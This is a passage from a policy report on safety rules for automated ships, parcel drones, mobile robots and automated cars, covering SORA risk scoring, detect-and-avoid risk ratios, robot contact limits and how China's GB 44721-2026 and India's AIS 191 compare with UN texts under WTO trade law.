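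The main risk is that practice diverges in the meantime. A company could register its ship wherever approval is easiest, and owners might later resist a stricter common rule that required expensive changes. In *Global cooperation brings breakthrough* (2026), Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency calls progress towards harmonised rules vital for consistency, fairness and safety.

Comparable reports would reduce this risk, but the IMO began without a common format. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and One Sea, an industry association, had asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. The working group ran out of time to discuss either proposal in May, and the committee left the framework, the reporting template and the design of a shared data store to its December session. Ships could therefore operate under the code for at least five months without a common way to report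 what happened. No outcome from the December session was public by 5 December 2026.

Even if the committee settles the framework in December, the IMO will have only about a year of reports before work on the mandatory text is due to start. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might need to change. DNV notes that the IMO can adopt the mandatory code without completing the trial phase.

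More time would help, but it would not produce strong statistics on accidents. Three years without a serious accident across 20 ships would show, at 95% confidence, only that the serious-accident rate was below about one per 20 ship-years. The trial phase is better suited to finding unclear clauses, near misses and data-link failures, which a few ships can reveal quickly.

A voluntary phase is therefore the better choice for now, provided that flag states share what they learn. The code requires each ship's certificate to include the gap analysis but does not require anyone to publish it. If the reporting template included the gap analysis, the IMO could compare how different flag states treated the same clause. The mandatory code could then adopt a common rule wherever they had all accepted similar alternatives, and the remaining differences would show the drafters which questions still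 needed tests.

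## Writing safety limits for drones and mobile robots

Drafters can review existing rules clause by clause for a driverless lorry or a crewless freighter, because these vehicles still pose most of the hazards those rules address. But rules for cars and ships set no limits on the danger of a parcel drone falling on someone or a two-legged warehouse robot toppling onto a worker, so drafters have to write new ones. They can borrow indicators from another field if they check each one.

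The check starts by comparing the new machine with the one the indicators come from.

| | Automated car | Parcel drone | Two-legged warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Mass and speed | Mass, speed and height | Slow walk, but a heavy body that can fall |
| Exposure | People on and beside the road | Anyone under the route, and crewed aircraft | Workers nearby |
| Fallback | Stops and stays stopped | Must fly until it lands | Must balance until it sits or lies down |
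| Supervision | Person in the seat or remote helper | Remote pilot, often far away | Worker with a stop button |

Drafters can then mark each indicator as reusable if it measures the same danger and the old limit still fits, or as needing rescaling if only the limit is wrong. An indicator needs replacing if a machine could score well on it and still be dangerous.

| Car indicator | Parcel drone | Two-legged robot |
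|---|---|---|
| Number of forged commands accepted | Reuse | Reuse |
| Time to collision | Rescale for aircraft speeds | Rescale for walking pace |
| Stopping distance | Replace with the area where the drone could come down | Replace with the time and space needed to reach a stable posture |

A stopped car with its brakes on stays put without power, but a multicopter that cuts its motors at 60 m falls for 3.5 seconds and hits the ground at 34 m/s (about 120 km/h), ignoring air resistance. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so it needs a place to land, enough energy to get there and perhaps a parachute in case the motors fail.

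On many industrial machines, the emergency stop cuts the power. If a walking robot 1.7 m tall lost power and toppled like a plank, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. It is safer for the robot to stop walking, crouch and then switch off. A standard could limit how long this takes and set a minimum distance for people to keep from the robot in the meantime.

### Product standards for small drones

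China's mandatory drone standard, GB 42590-2023, covers micro, light and small drones but not model aircraft. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Standardization Development of Civil Drones*, went through its 17 areas, which fall into roughly three groups:

| Purpose | Areas |
|---|---|
| Keeping to permitted airspace and being identifiable | Electronic fence, remote identification, lights, marking, instruction manual |
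| Staying under control | Emergency handling, controllability, data-link protection, electromagnetic compatibility, wind resistance, parts that cannot be fitted wrongly |
| Limiting physical harm | Structural strength, edges and blades, drop test, power system, obstacle sensing and avoidance, noise |

Some requirements are numerical. For example, the main structure must withstand 1.33 times the maximum take-off weight. Others offer a choice, such as the requirement that a light or small drone that loses its data link or runs low on energy be able to do at least one of several things, such as hover, return, land or open a parachute. Under a literal reading, a drone that can only hover would comply, even though it would fall when its battery ran out. A better clause would match each failure to a response that works for it.

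In the drop test, a micro or light drone with a lithium-ion battery falls 10 m and must not catch fire or explode. The drone hits the ground at about 14 m/s, but the test does not measure how badly that impact would injure a person. As Zhao and colleagues describe them, none of the 17 areas limits impact energy. The risk of injury from an impact therefore depends largely on where the drone is allowed to fly.

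China brought 14 of the areas into force on 1 January 2024, five months early, to coincide with new flight regulations. The requirements for remote identification, controllability and data-link protection kept their original June date. According to SESEC, a separate mandatory standard, GB 46860-2025, will require a 20-character identification code from January 2027, and drones already in use will have 36 months to comply.

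ISO's drone subcommittee had published 25 standards by late 2024. Several are test methods, including ones for vibration, low air pressure and injuries from rotor blades. ISO 24355 sets requirements for the flight controls of multicopters up to 25 kg, but BSI's *Flight control system for civil small and light multicopter unmanned aircraft system* notes that the standard does not cover fully autonomous flight. These standards can help a laboratory test the hardware, but a regulator still has to decide how safe a particular flight must be.

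### How SORA assesses a flight

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by a group of aviation authorities called JARUS, rates the whole operation, including the aircraft, the place and the crew. *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours, counting only people not involved in the operation. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is less than one per 10 million flight hours in mainly uncontrolled airspace and less than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

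The applicant works out two risk classes. The ground risk class depends on the drone's size, top speed and the number of people below. The air risk class, from *a* to *d*, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. A table combines them into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. The higher the level, the more the operator must do to keep the flight under control, and the stronger the evidence must be.

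Suppose a company wants to fly parcels over a suburb by drone, out of the pilot's sight. The details are invented, but the scores come from SORA 2.5.

| Step | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk | 2 m across, top speed 30 m/s, at most 3,000 people per km² | 6 |
| Shelter | The drone would not break through a roof, so people indoors are protected | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Parachute | Tests show that it cuts the risk of death by about 90% | 5 − 1 = 4 |
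| Air risk | Crewed aircraft are rare but not absent | *b* |
| Assurance level | Ground class 4 and air class *b* | SAIL III |
| Surrounding area | 5.4 km, or three minutes at top speed; 2,000 people per km² on average; no crowd of 40,000 within 1 km | Low containment requirement |

The SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, such as trained crew, sound maintenance and a suitable radio link. At low robustness, the operator usually only has to declare that it meets the objective. Medium robustness normally requires supporting evidence, and high robustness requires verification by a competent third party. Without the parachute, the ground class would stay at 5 and the operation would need SAIL IV.

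| Robustness required | Objectives at SAIL III | Objectives at SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 4 |
| Medium | 9 | 12 |
| Low | 6 | 1 |
| Not required | 1 | 0 |

The parachute also changes where the drone lands. SORA suggests an initial safety buffer on the ground as wide as the drone's flight height, here 100 m. Descending by parachute from that height at 5 m/s in an 8 m/s wind, the drone would drift 160 m, so the buffer would need to be wider. If the wider buffer included a district with more than 5,000 people per km², the initial ground class would rise to 7 and the operation would return to SAIL IV. An assessor should therefore ask for the buffer to be recalculated before accepting the credit for the parachute.

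In air class *c*, the same flight would need SAIL IV with or without the parachute. SORA also does not yet cover collisions between drones, which are left for a future version, so a company flying hundreds of drones over one suburb needs a separate way to keep them apart.

A SAIL is a level of confidence, not a measured probability. A fleet would have to fly about 3 million hours without a death on the ground to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate of such deaths is below the target. Authorities therefore have to trust that an operator who meets the objectives will lose control of a drone rarely enough.

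SORA is already shaping official rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses its concepts in the *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), and Britain has its own version of SORA. According to *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the UK CAA is working with JARUS on updated accident data.

### Risk ratios for avoiding other aircraft

A drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight usually needs a "detect and avoid" system to replace the pilot's eyes. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), known as F3442, judges such systems by **risk ratios**:

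risk ratio = chance of a bad outcome with the system ÷ chance without it

One ratio covers near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 ft (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically. The other covers loss of "well clear", a larger safety zone of 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically. For encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their position, the limits are 0.3 for near collisions and 0.5 for loss of well clear.

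Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 encounters. There are 400 near collisions without the system and 110 with it, a ratio of 0.275, so the system passes the first limit. But if it reduces losses of well clear only from 3,000 to 1,650, a ratio of 0.55, it fails the second limit. Such a system tends to turn away at the last moment, which the second limit is meant to prevent.

The limits are meant to make a drone at least as good as two human pilots looking out for each other. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), checked this with 137 pilots at a Mississippi university. The pilots spotted the other aircraft in 43% of 431 encounters with crewed aircraft. They saw only 6 of 24 helicopters that approached head-on. The researchers used these results in simulations and found that the ASTM limits were broadly in line with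 human performance.

The pilots flew in good visibility around one airport, and many were students, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the study shows that human lookout is a low benchmark. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) also found the limit of 0.3 at least as safe as existing encounters between crewed aircraft, and suggested that better modelling might justify a looser limit.

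Loosening it would be risky if traffic is growing, because a ratio does not count encounters. That paper puts the chance that a near collision with a small drone becomes an actual collision at 0.0006 to 0.001. Suppose a drone without the system would have one near collision every 10,000 hours. With a ratio of 0.3 and the higher of those chances, the collision rate is:

10⁻⁴ × 0.3 × 0.001 = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

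This meets SORA's target of 10⁻⁷ for uncontrolled airspace. If heavier traffic raised the encounter rate to one every 1,000 hours, the same system would produce 3 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, three times the target. A risk ratio therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the encounter rate. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), assumes no more than one encounter every four days on average.

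*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the size of the near-collision zone is based on typical crewed aircraft and that researchers have proposed smaller zones for drones. Under the current size, two parcel drones on parallel routes 100 m apart would count as having a near collision every time they passed, although each is only 2 m wide. The 2025 edition of the ASTM standard, F3442-25, adds a smaller measure for encounters between drones but leaves its limits to be set later. In July 2025, ASTM opened a project to reconsider the existing ratios in light of the ASSURE research, according to its *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025).

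### The delayed US rule and its reliance on industry standards

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Congress required a final rule within 16 months, and an executive order set an earlier deadline, in April. The White House had been reviewing the text since 10 July (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

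Under the proposal, the FAA would accept drones that meet industry consensus standards it has approved, rather than certifying each design, as Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg). Companies that supply traffic data to keep aircraft apart would also have to follow such standards, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

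This would let the FAA update technical details without rewriting the rule. It would also give standards committees much of the power to decide how safe a drone must be. If the FAA accepted F3442, for example, companies that chose that route would in practice have to meet the 0.3 limit to enter the market. The FAA could keep more control by stating its own safety target and checking whether each standard achieves it.

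The most disputed part of the proposal concerns right of way. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some areas, though not near airports. The ASSURE study gives reason to doubt this duty, because a pilot cannot yield to a drone that nobody on board has seen. Its pilots spotted only 22 of the 50 drones they overtook, even though those drones had an 18 ft (5.5 m) wingspan. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on right of way and on electronic equipment that makes aircraft detectable.

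### Force and pressure limits for robots near people

Standards for factory robots need limits on contact as well as distance, because a robot may safely brush against a worker, whereas aircraft must never touch. The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that sets a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body.

The force limit for the chest is 140 N when the robot traps a person against something, and 280 N for a brief knock from which the person can recoil. The limit for the face is 65 N, with no higher allowance for a knock. The pressure limit covers hard or pointed parts. A padded surface that presses with 100 N over 10 cm² exerts 10 N/cm², but a tool tip of 0.5 cm² pressing with the same force exerts 200 N/cm², well above the 120 N/cm² allowed on the breastbone.

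To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring:

*v* = *F* ÷ √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ

Here *F* is the permitted force, *k* the stiffness of the body part, *m*ᵣ the robot's effective moving mass and *m*ₕ that of the body part. For the chest, *k* is 25,000 N/m and *m*ₕ is 40 kg. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may therefore hit the chest at up to 0.63 m/s, but a 300 kg mobile robot at only 0.30 m/s. If the mobile robot were moving at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the formula gives a force of about 1,300 N, more than four times the limit. To move at a useful speed, a heavy mobile robot therefore has to detect people and stop before it reaches them.

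The pressure limits are based on tests of when contact starts to hurt healthy adults. They are suitable for factories but not for pavements, where a robot may encounter a toddler whose head is level with its bumper.

### Which standard covers which ground robot

ISO revised its main factory-robot standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 its installation. The new part 2 incorporates ISO/TS 15066 and refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "cobots", according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*. The new term makes sense because an otherwise safe robot can become dangerous when it holds a sharp tool.

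ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around a building. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and names autonomous mobile robots as an example, as Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* notes. But ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that must actively balance. Factories already use such robots, according to the proposal for a new standard that BSI published.

The draft of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots, but only in workplaces closed to the public. A planned second part will cover their integration into a workplace. The first part has reached the committee stage. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year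 timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is likely around mid-2028.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027. It requires that, where relevant, a supervisor can remotely stop autonomous mobile machinery or move it to a safe position and state. The second option suits a robot that would fall if it lost power. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

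A European version of ISO 25785-1 is in preparation, but unless it appears early, makers of balancing robots will have about 18 months without a dedicated standard to support their case. They can still borrow from existing standards such as ISO 10218, whose limits on sharp edges and trapped fingers should carry over. The emergency stop and the size of the protected zone need new rules.

### Delivery vehicles in China

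Low-speed delivery vehicles fit no existing class of machine. A typical one is a driverless box on wheels that carries parcels on public streets. It has no cab, so ordinary vehicle rules on seats and crash protection make little sense. It is much too heavy to class as a bicycle, and standards for factory trucks do not cover public roads.

Chinese cities have filled the gap with local trial rules. In May 2021, Beijing's automated-driving zone issued rules for these vehicles, gave identification codes to three companies' vehicles, and treated them as non-motor vehicles, the class that includes electric bicycles.

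That choice settles which lane delivery vehicles use, but the limits for bicycles need checking because the vehicles can be much heavier. An electric bicycle and its rider, together 130 kg, have about 3.1 kJ of kinetic energy at 25 km/h. An 800 kg delivery vehicle has 6.9 kJ at only 15 km/h and 19.3 kJ at 25 km/h. The delivery vehicle would have to slow to about 10 km/h to match the bicycle's energy.

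| Borrowed rule | Decision for a delivery vehicle |
|---|---|
| Car rule: detect and avoid pedestrians | Reuse |
| Bicycle rule: maximum speed | Rescale for the greater mass |
| Car rule: protect occupants in a crash | Replace with protection for people the vehicle hits |
| Bicycle rule: the rider moves a stranded machine | Replace with a time limit for remote help or recovery |

Local trials let a city learn from a few vehicles before the country sets a limit, but a company may have to use different speeds, equipment and paperwork in each city. As with the trial phase for ships, a shared reporting format would make the results easier to compare.

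### How a wrongly borrowed indicator shows itself

Sometimes a safety test gives nearly the same result in every case. If every pass between parcel drones counts as a near collision, the count does not help distinguish dangerous routes from safe ones. A test can also be so lenient that every product passes but people still get hurt.

A more serious sign is that the action that passes the test creates a new danger. Zhao and colleagues found that drone makers were using a battery standard written for portable electronics. A damaged battery can pass by cutting power, which only turns off a phone but makes a flying drone fall. The standard can still be used to test for fire, but it also needs to require that the battery supply power long enough for the drone to land.

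Repeated requests for exemptions are another warning sign, especially when they all concern the same clause. The clause may depend on something the new machine lacks, such as a driver's seat or a way to lose power safely.

Before adopting an indicator, drafters can look for these problems by checking it against both accidents and ordinary operation, as with the driver models for cars. If the new machine has had too few accidents, they can cause failures on a test site, for example by cutting a drone's radio link or pushing a robot off balance. A robot should fail an emergency-stop test if it ends up lying on top of a dummy, even if its power went off within the required time.

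## Comparing a national draft with the international text

A carmaker that sells one automated car in several countries has to meet the rules of each. Any difference between a national text and the international one may cost it another round of tests, a separate version of the software or access to that market. Some differences deal with local dangers. Others are left over from an old edition or a loose translation, and nobody would defend them if asked. A drafting committee can tell which is which by working in a fixed order:

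1. **Find the international text.** Record its number, edition and amendments. More than one text may be relevant. For a motorway car at Level 3, both GTR No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 157 are.
2. **Compare clause by clause.** For each requirement, set the scope, definitions, indicator, threshold, test and evidence side by side.
3. **Classify each difference.** The national clause may be reworded, more specific, stricter, looser, new or missing.
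4. **Justify the difference or remove it.** Somebody should be able to name the hazard or local condition behind it. If nobody can, the international wording goes back in.
5. **Declare the degree of correspondence.** Readers then know how far they can rely on the international text.
6. **Notify trading partners** while the draft can still change.

### What trade law requires

Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must use a relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for their technical regulations if the standard exists or is about to be completed. They may depart from it if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as safety, national security, environmental protection or the prevention of deception. The article lists climate, geography and fundamental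 technological problems as examples of good reasons. A country with long winters could therefore justify an extra braking test on ice, but it could not justify a departure by its wish to help a domestic sensor maker.

The best-known ruling on the article concerns sardines. The European Union allowed only one species to be sold as sardines, while an international food standard allowed others if the name included a qualifier, such as the country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a regulation that contradicts a standard cannot be based on it. It also held that Peru, as the complaining country, had to prove that the international standard would have been effective and appropriate, and found that Peru had done so. Drafters can therefore defend an extra requirement more easily if it leaves the international one intact than if it conflicts with it.

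It is less clear whether a GTR counts as an international standard in this sense, because the agreement does not list the bodies whose texts qualify. The European Union and South Korea settled this between themselves by naming the UN vehicle forum in their trade agreement. If a GTR does count, the words "about to be completed" matter for China, because the UN working party had adopted the draft GTR three weeks before China opened its main consultation. China therefore could not have argued that there was no international standard to follow.

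A country must notify other WTO members of a draft that may significantly affect trade if no international standard exists or if the draft departs from one. If asked, it must also identify the parts that deviate, where possible. The WTO agreement requires a "reasonable time" for comments, and the WTO committee in charge recommends at least 60 days. In an emergency, a country may adopt the rule first and notify afterwards. Otherwise it should normally leave at least six months between publication and entry into force, and the interval for GB 44721-2026 is eleven months.

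Article 5.6 imposes a parallel duty for test and approval procedures. The WTO (2025) circulated a Chinese notification of this kind on vehicles in November 2025.

The notifications often give little help with a comparison. One from China, circulated by the WTO, concerns emergency braking in cars and light vans. It allows 60 days for comments. China left the field for relevant documents blank, even though UN Regulation No. 152 deals with the same systems. In another notification (WTO, 2025), China listed "harmonization" among its objectives but again named no document, so a foreign manufacturer has to work out for itself which text the draft is meant to align with.

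### Identical, modified and not equivalent

ISO/IEC Guide 21 defines three degrees to which a national standard can correspond to an international one.

| Degree | What the national body may change | If a product meets one text, does it meet the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (IDT) | Minor editorial points, such as the decimal sign or a printing error | Yes, in both directions |
| Modified (MOD) | Technical content, if the standard lists and explains each change | Only where the listed changes do not matter |
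| Not equivalent (NEQ) | Anything, without listing the changes | Nobody can tell without a full comparison |

The last column gives the practical test, which Guide 21 calls the "vice versa principle": whatever is acceptable under one text is acceptable under the other. Only an identical standard satisfies it, but a modified standard can still be easy to use because a manufacturer needs to check only the listed changes. A standard that is not equivalent does not count as an adoption, even if it copies most of the international text.

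China uses the same three degrees. Its Standardization Law calls for adopting international standards in light of national conditions, and GB/T 1.2-2020 sets out how to draft a Chinese document on the basis of an ISO or IEC one. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists several results:

| Chinese standard | International text | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| GB/T 46194-2025, cybersecurity engineering | ISO/SAE 21434:2021 | Identical |
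| GB/T 46896-2025, vocabulary of test scenarios | ISO 34501:2022 | Modified |
| GB/T 46958-2025, scenario-based safety evaluation | ISO 34502:2022 | Modified |
| GB/T 47126-2026, interface between sensors and data fusion | ISO 23150:2023 | Modified |

Even the Chinese vocabulary is a modified adoption of ISO's, so an engineer cannot assume that a Chinese term for a test scenario has its ISO meaning. Britain, by contrast, adopted ISO's 2025 specification for automated driving systems unchanged, as BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), which is labelled "identical".

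The degrees also matter when international documents cite national standards. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would name GB/T 34590 and GB/T 43267, the Chinese counterparts of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as references in the UN guidance on automated driving. An assessor in Europe who receives a safety case based on the Chinese standards will need to know how they differ from the ISO originals.

The Chinese drafting rules cover how a standard should describe its relation to an ISO or IEC document, but they do not directly apply to UN regulations. That may be why the public descriptions of GB 44721-2026 vary so much. Three of them give no degree of correspondence: China's representative at the UN called it "based on" the draft GTR, the industry ministry says it covers the GTR's core, and SESEC says it aligns with the GTR but goes further.

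### GB 44721-2026 beside GTR No. 26

On 26 June 2026, the last day of the UN session that adopted the GTR, Xinhua reported the ministry's claim that the national text, then awaiting approval, covered all of the GTR's core technical content. The ministry also said the text added more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, fuller duties to train and inform users, and standard test scenarios.

The most detailed English account of the clauses is Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), which describes the 62-page draft of that spring. Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explained the final version to Xinhua in August. Set beside the GTR, the main provisions look like this:

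| Subject | GTR No. 26 | GB 44721-2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Passenger and goods vehicles with an ADS | The same vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, without automated parking | Narrower |
| Benchmark | Competent and careful driver; no unreasonable risk | Qualified and attentive driver; no unreasonable risk | Reworded |
| Company and evidence | Safety management system and safety case | Both, with a long annex on the content of the safety case | More specific |
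| Checking the user | The person must be awake and correctly seated | Seat, belt and at least two signs of alertness, judged in cycles of up to 30 seconds | More specific |
| Stopping when the system cannot go on | Mitigated risk condition | Level 3: at the roadside, clear of traffic. Level 4: in a safe area, clear of traffic | More specific |
| Remote assistance | Left for later amendments | Limited for Level 4 | New |
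| User information | General provisions on users | Set topics, through several channels | More specific |
| Tests | Simulation, track and road | The same three, with standard scenarios | New scenarios |
| Data recording | In an annex | In a separate standard, GB 44497-2024 | Moved |

A fair comparison sets the GTR beside the whole Chinese package, which also includes standards on cybersecurity and software updates. Comparing only the two documents in the table would make the last row look like a gap. Some of the package is still unfinished. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, a mandatory standard on exchanging data about safety events received its project number on 30 September 2026, with an 18-month schedule. New models will have to meet GB 44721-2026 well before that schedule ends. Automated parking is in a similar position, since its standard has a proposed start date of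 January 2028.

If the national text covers the GTR's core, as the ministry claims, a car that passes in China should also meet that core, which helps Chinese exporters. But a car built to the GTR could still fail in China if it does not meet the requirements that the national text adds.

### Whether a car that meets the GTR could fail in China

Suppose the user of a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over on a motorway. A manufacturer might argue under the GTR that stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is an acceptable mitigated risk condition, as it was under the original Regulation No. 157. Sidley reports that the Chinese draft required the system to be able to change lanes and stop where the car would not obstruct traffic. A car that can only stop in its lane would fail that requirement, and paperwork could not fix this, because the car needs sensors that detect traffic far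 enough behind and beside it to change lanes safely.

The Chinese text requires a car to check the driver using at least two indicators, such as closed eyes and a lowered head. A car that monitored only the eyelids might satisfy an assessor applying the GTR's general duty, but it would fail in China. Regulation No. 157 also requires two signs within 30 seconds that the driver is available, so a car already approved under it should need little new work. A drafter who compared the Chinese text only with the GTR would wrongly classify the requirement as unique to China.

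According to Sidley, the draft tied a Level 3 car's permitted speed to how far the car can perceive and how hard it can brake. For example, a car that reliably detects a stationary obstacle at 100 m, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² could travel at up to about 105 km/h. A competent and careful driver would also drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, so a car with a sound safety case under the GTR should already respect this limit. The Chinese clause mostly makes the duty easier to check.

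The final standard covers remote assistance at Level 4, as TechNode reported when the text became public. The June draft required the system to manage risks without relying on remote help for the driving task, according to Internet Info Agency. Under the earlier draft, according to Sidley, remote staff could assist after events such as a collision, a malfunction or a passenger request. The UN group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first version of the GTR did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

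A robotaxi company would therefore have trouble complying in China if its staff routinely steer cars past roadworks with a joystick. It would have less trouble if they only confirm that the road ahead is closed, and the car plans and drives its own way round. This addition is the most likely to cause a conflict later, because the UN may eventually adopt a different rule.

According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer has to explain the level of automation, its limits and the user's changing role through the manual, its website, the screen in the car and other channels. A manufacturer that put everything in a printed manual could fail this requirement even if its car drives well. Adding the other channels is cheap, and it addresses a real danger, because a user who thinks a Level 3 car is a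 Level 4 car may go to sleep.

**Standard test scenarios.** Sun gave electric bicycles as an example of a scenario that China added for its own traffic. The GTR expects a car to cope with all the road users it will meet, so in principle a compliant car should pass. In practice the result depends on what its manufacturer has tested. Suppose a rider comes into view 10 m to the side of the car's path, on course to meet a car travelling at 50 km/h. (The values are invented.)

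| Rider | Speed | Time until the paths cross | Car's distance from that point | Car's stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bicycle | 15 km/h | 2.4 s | 33 m | 23 m |
| Electric bicycle | 25 km/h | 1.4 s | 20 m | 23 m |

The car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² in both cases. It stops for the bicycle with 10 m to spare but cannot stop in time for the electric one. A manufacturer whose safety case assumes slower European cyclists could unexpectedly fail this test. The addition is also the easiest to justify under Article 2.4, because it reflects who uses the road and does not change the rest of the GTR's approach to testing.

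On this evidence, a Level 3 car is more likely to need engineering changes than a Level 4 one. Sidley found that the draft's few numerical criteria applied largely to Level 3, while the Level 4 provisions were shorter and more general. This may reflect experience with Level 3 cars, as China had conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025, according to the industry ministry's announcement of the standard. But general wording does not make approval easy, and Sidley warns that the draft's reliance on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" could leave the approving authorities with considerable discretion. Assessors could demand different evidence even where the GTR and the Chinese text use the same wording.

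### India's near-copy of Regulation No. 157

The Automotive Research Association of India (ARAI), which serves as secretariat for the country's vehicle standards, issued India's draft standard for automated lane-keeping, AIS 191, under the title *Uniform provisions concerning the approval of vehicles* (2022). The draft was open for comment from 10 May to 10 June 2022.

Most of the driving requirements match the UN text, including the following distances and the formula for cut-ins. The changes are mostly administrative:

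| Subject | Regulation No. 157 | Draft AIS 191 | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Technical service | Test agency | None |
| Electromagnetic interference | UN regulation | Indian standard AIS 004 (Part 3), in brackets | Depends on whether the two have the same limits |
| Emergency braking signal | UN regulation | Indian standard IS 15986 or AIS 151 | Same question |
| Obeying traffic rules | Required | Required, but the whole clause is in brackets | Large, if the committee deleted it |

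A car that met the UN regulation as it stood in September 2021 would probably need no new driving software for India. That saves manufacturers money and lets Indian assessors use experience from other countries. Anyone comparing the two texts still needs to follow the cross-references, because a car could meet every numerical requirement in the main text and fail an Indian limit on interference.

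The weakness of copying is that the draft also adopts the UN drafters' assumptions about roads. The cut-in rule starts when the other vehicle's tyre is 0.3 m past a visible lane marking. Where the marking has worn away, nobody can tell when that happens. A motorcyclist riding along the line between two lanes may never get 0.3 m past it, and the draft's clauses on the driving task contain no separate limit for motorcycles. India could have kept the UN formula and added a motorcycle scenario, much as China did for electric bicycles. The draft's scope reduces the problem a little, since the system may operate only on roads with a central barrier and without pedestrians or cyclists.

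The draft also shows signs of hurried copying. One clause refers to the requirements of "this Regulation", although the document is a standard, so it is unclear whether the clause means AIS 191 or the UN text. The definition of the software identification number has "R15X" instead of the UN regulation's "R157", then leaves a blank for an Indian standard number. These are small faults that can be corrected during the consultation.

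### How comparisons go wrong

The Chinese standard's benchmark is a driver who is *hege* and *zhuanzhu*. Internet Info Agency translated the pair as "qualified and attentive" in June 2026 and as "competent and attentive" in August. The GTR uses "competent and careful". A driver who watches a parked van is attentive, but a careful driver would also slow down when passing it. "Qualified" might mean only that the driver has a licence. The separate ban on unreasonable risk probably keeps the practical difference small, but a manufacturer should confirm this before seeking approval. Sidley's comparison relies on a machine translation, which is good enough to identify the main differences but not to settle the meaning of individual words.

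The operational design domain (ODD) is a more technical example. Chinese standards mainly use a wider term, the design operating condition, which GB/T 45312-2025 defines as the ODD plus the state of the vehicle and the people in it. A car on a dry motorway whose driver has unfastened the seat belt may be inside its ODD but outside its design operating condition. If a translator writes "ODD" for both terms, a clause that forbids the system from switching on in that situation will no longer appear to do so.

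Two standards can set the same threshold but test it differently. Regulation No. 157 and the Chinese standard both use two indicators and a 30-second period to check the driver. Under the UN rule, the check always covers the previous 30 seconds, so a driver who falls asleep counts as unavailable 30 seconds after the last sign of alertness. Sun described the Chinese rule in terms of cycles of up to 30 seconds. If a laboratory accepted separate, consecutive cycles, a driver could fall asleep one second into a cycle, pass it because of that first second, and fail only at the end of the next, 59 seconds after falling asleep. At 100 km/h, the car would have travelled 1.6 km by then, compared with 0.8 km under the UN rule. The matching numbers don't rule out this reading, though the Chinese test method may.

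The Indian draft relied on the "latest version" of Regulation No. 157 and gave its date as 30 September 2021. Twelve days after the comment period closed, the UN forum voted to raise the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and to allow automatic lane changes. The phrase "latest version" and the 2021 date then referred to different texts. Chinese standards, such as the 2024 recommended standard published by Code of China, avoid this problem with a stock clause under which a dated reference means only that edition and an undated one means the latest.

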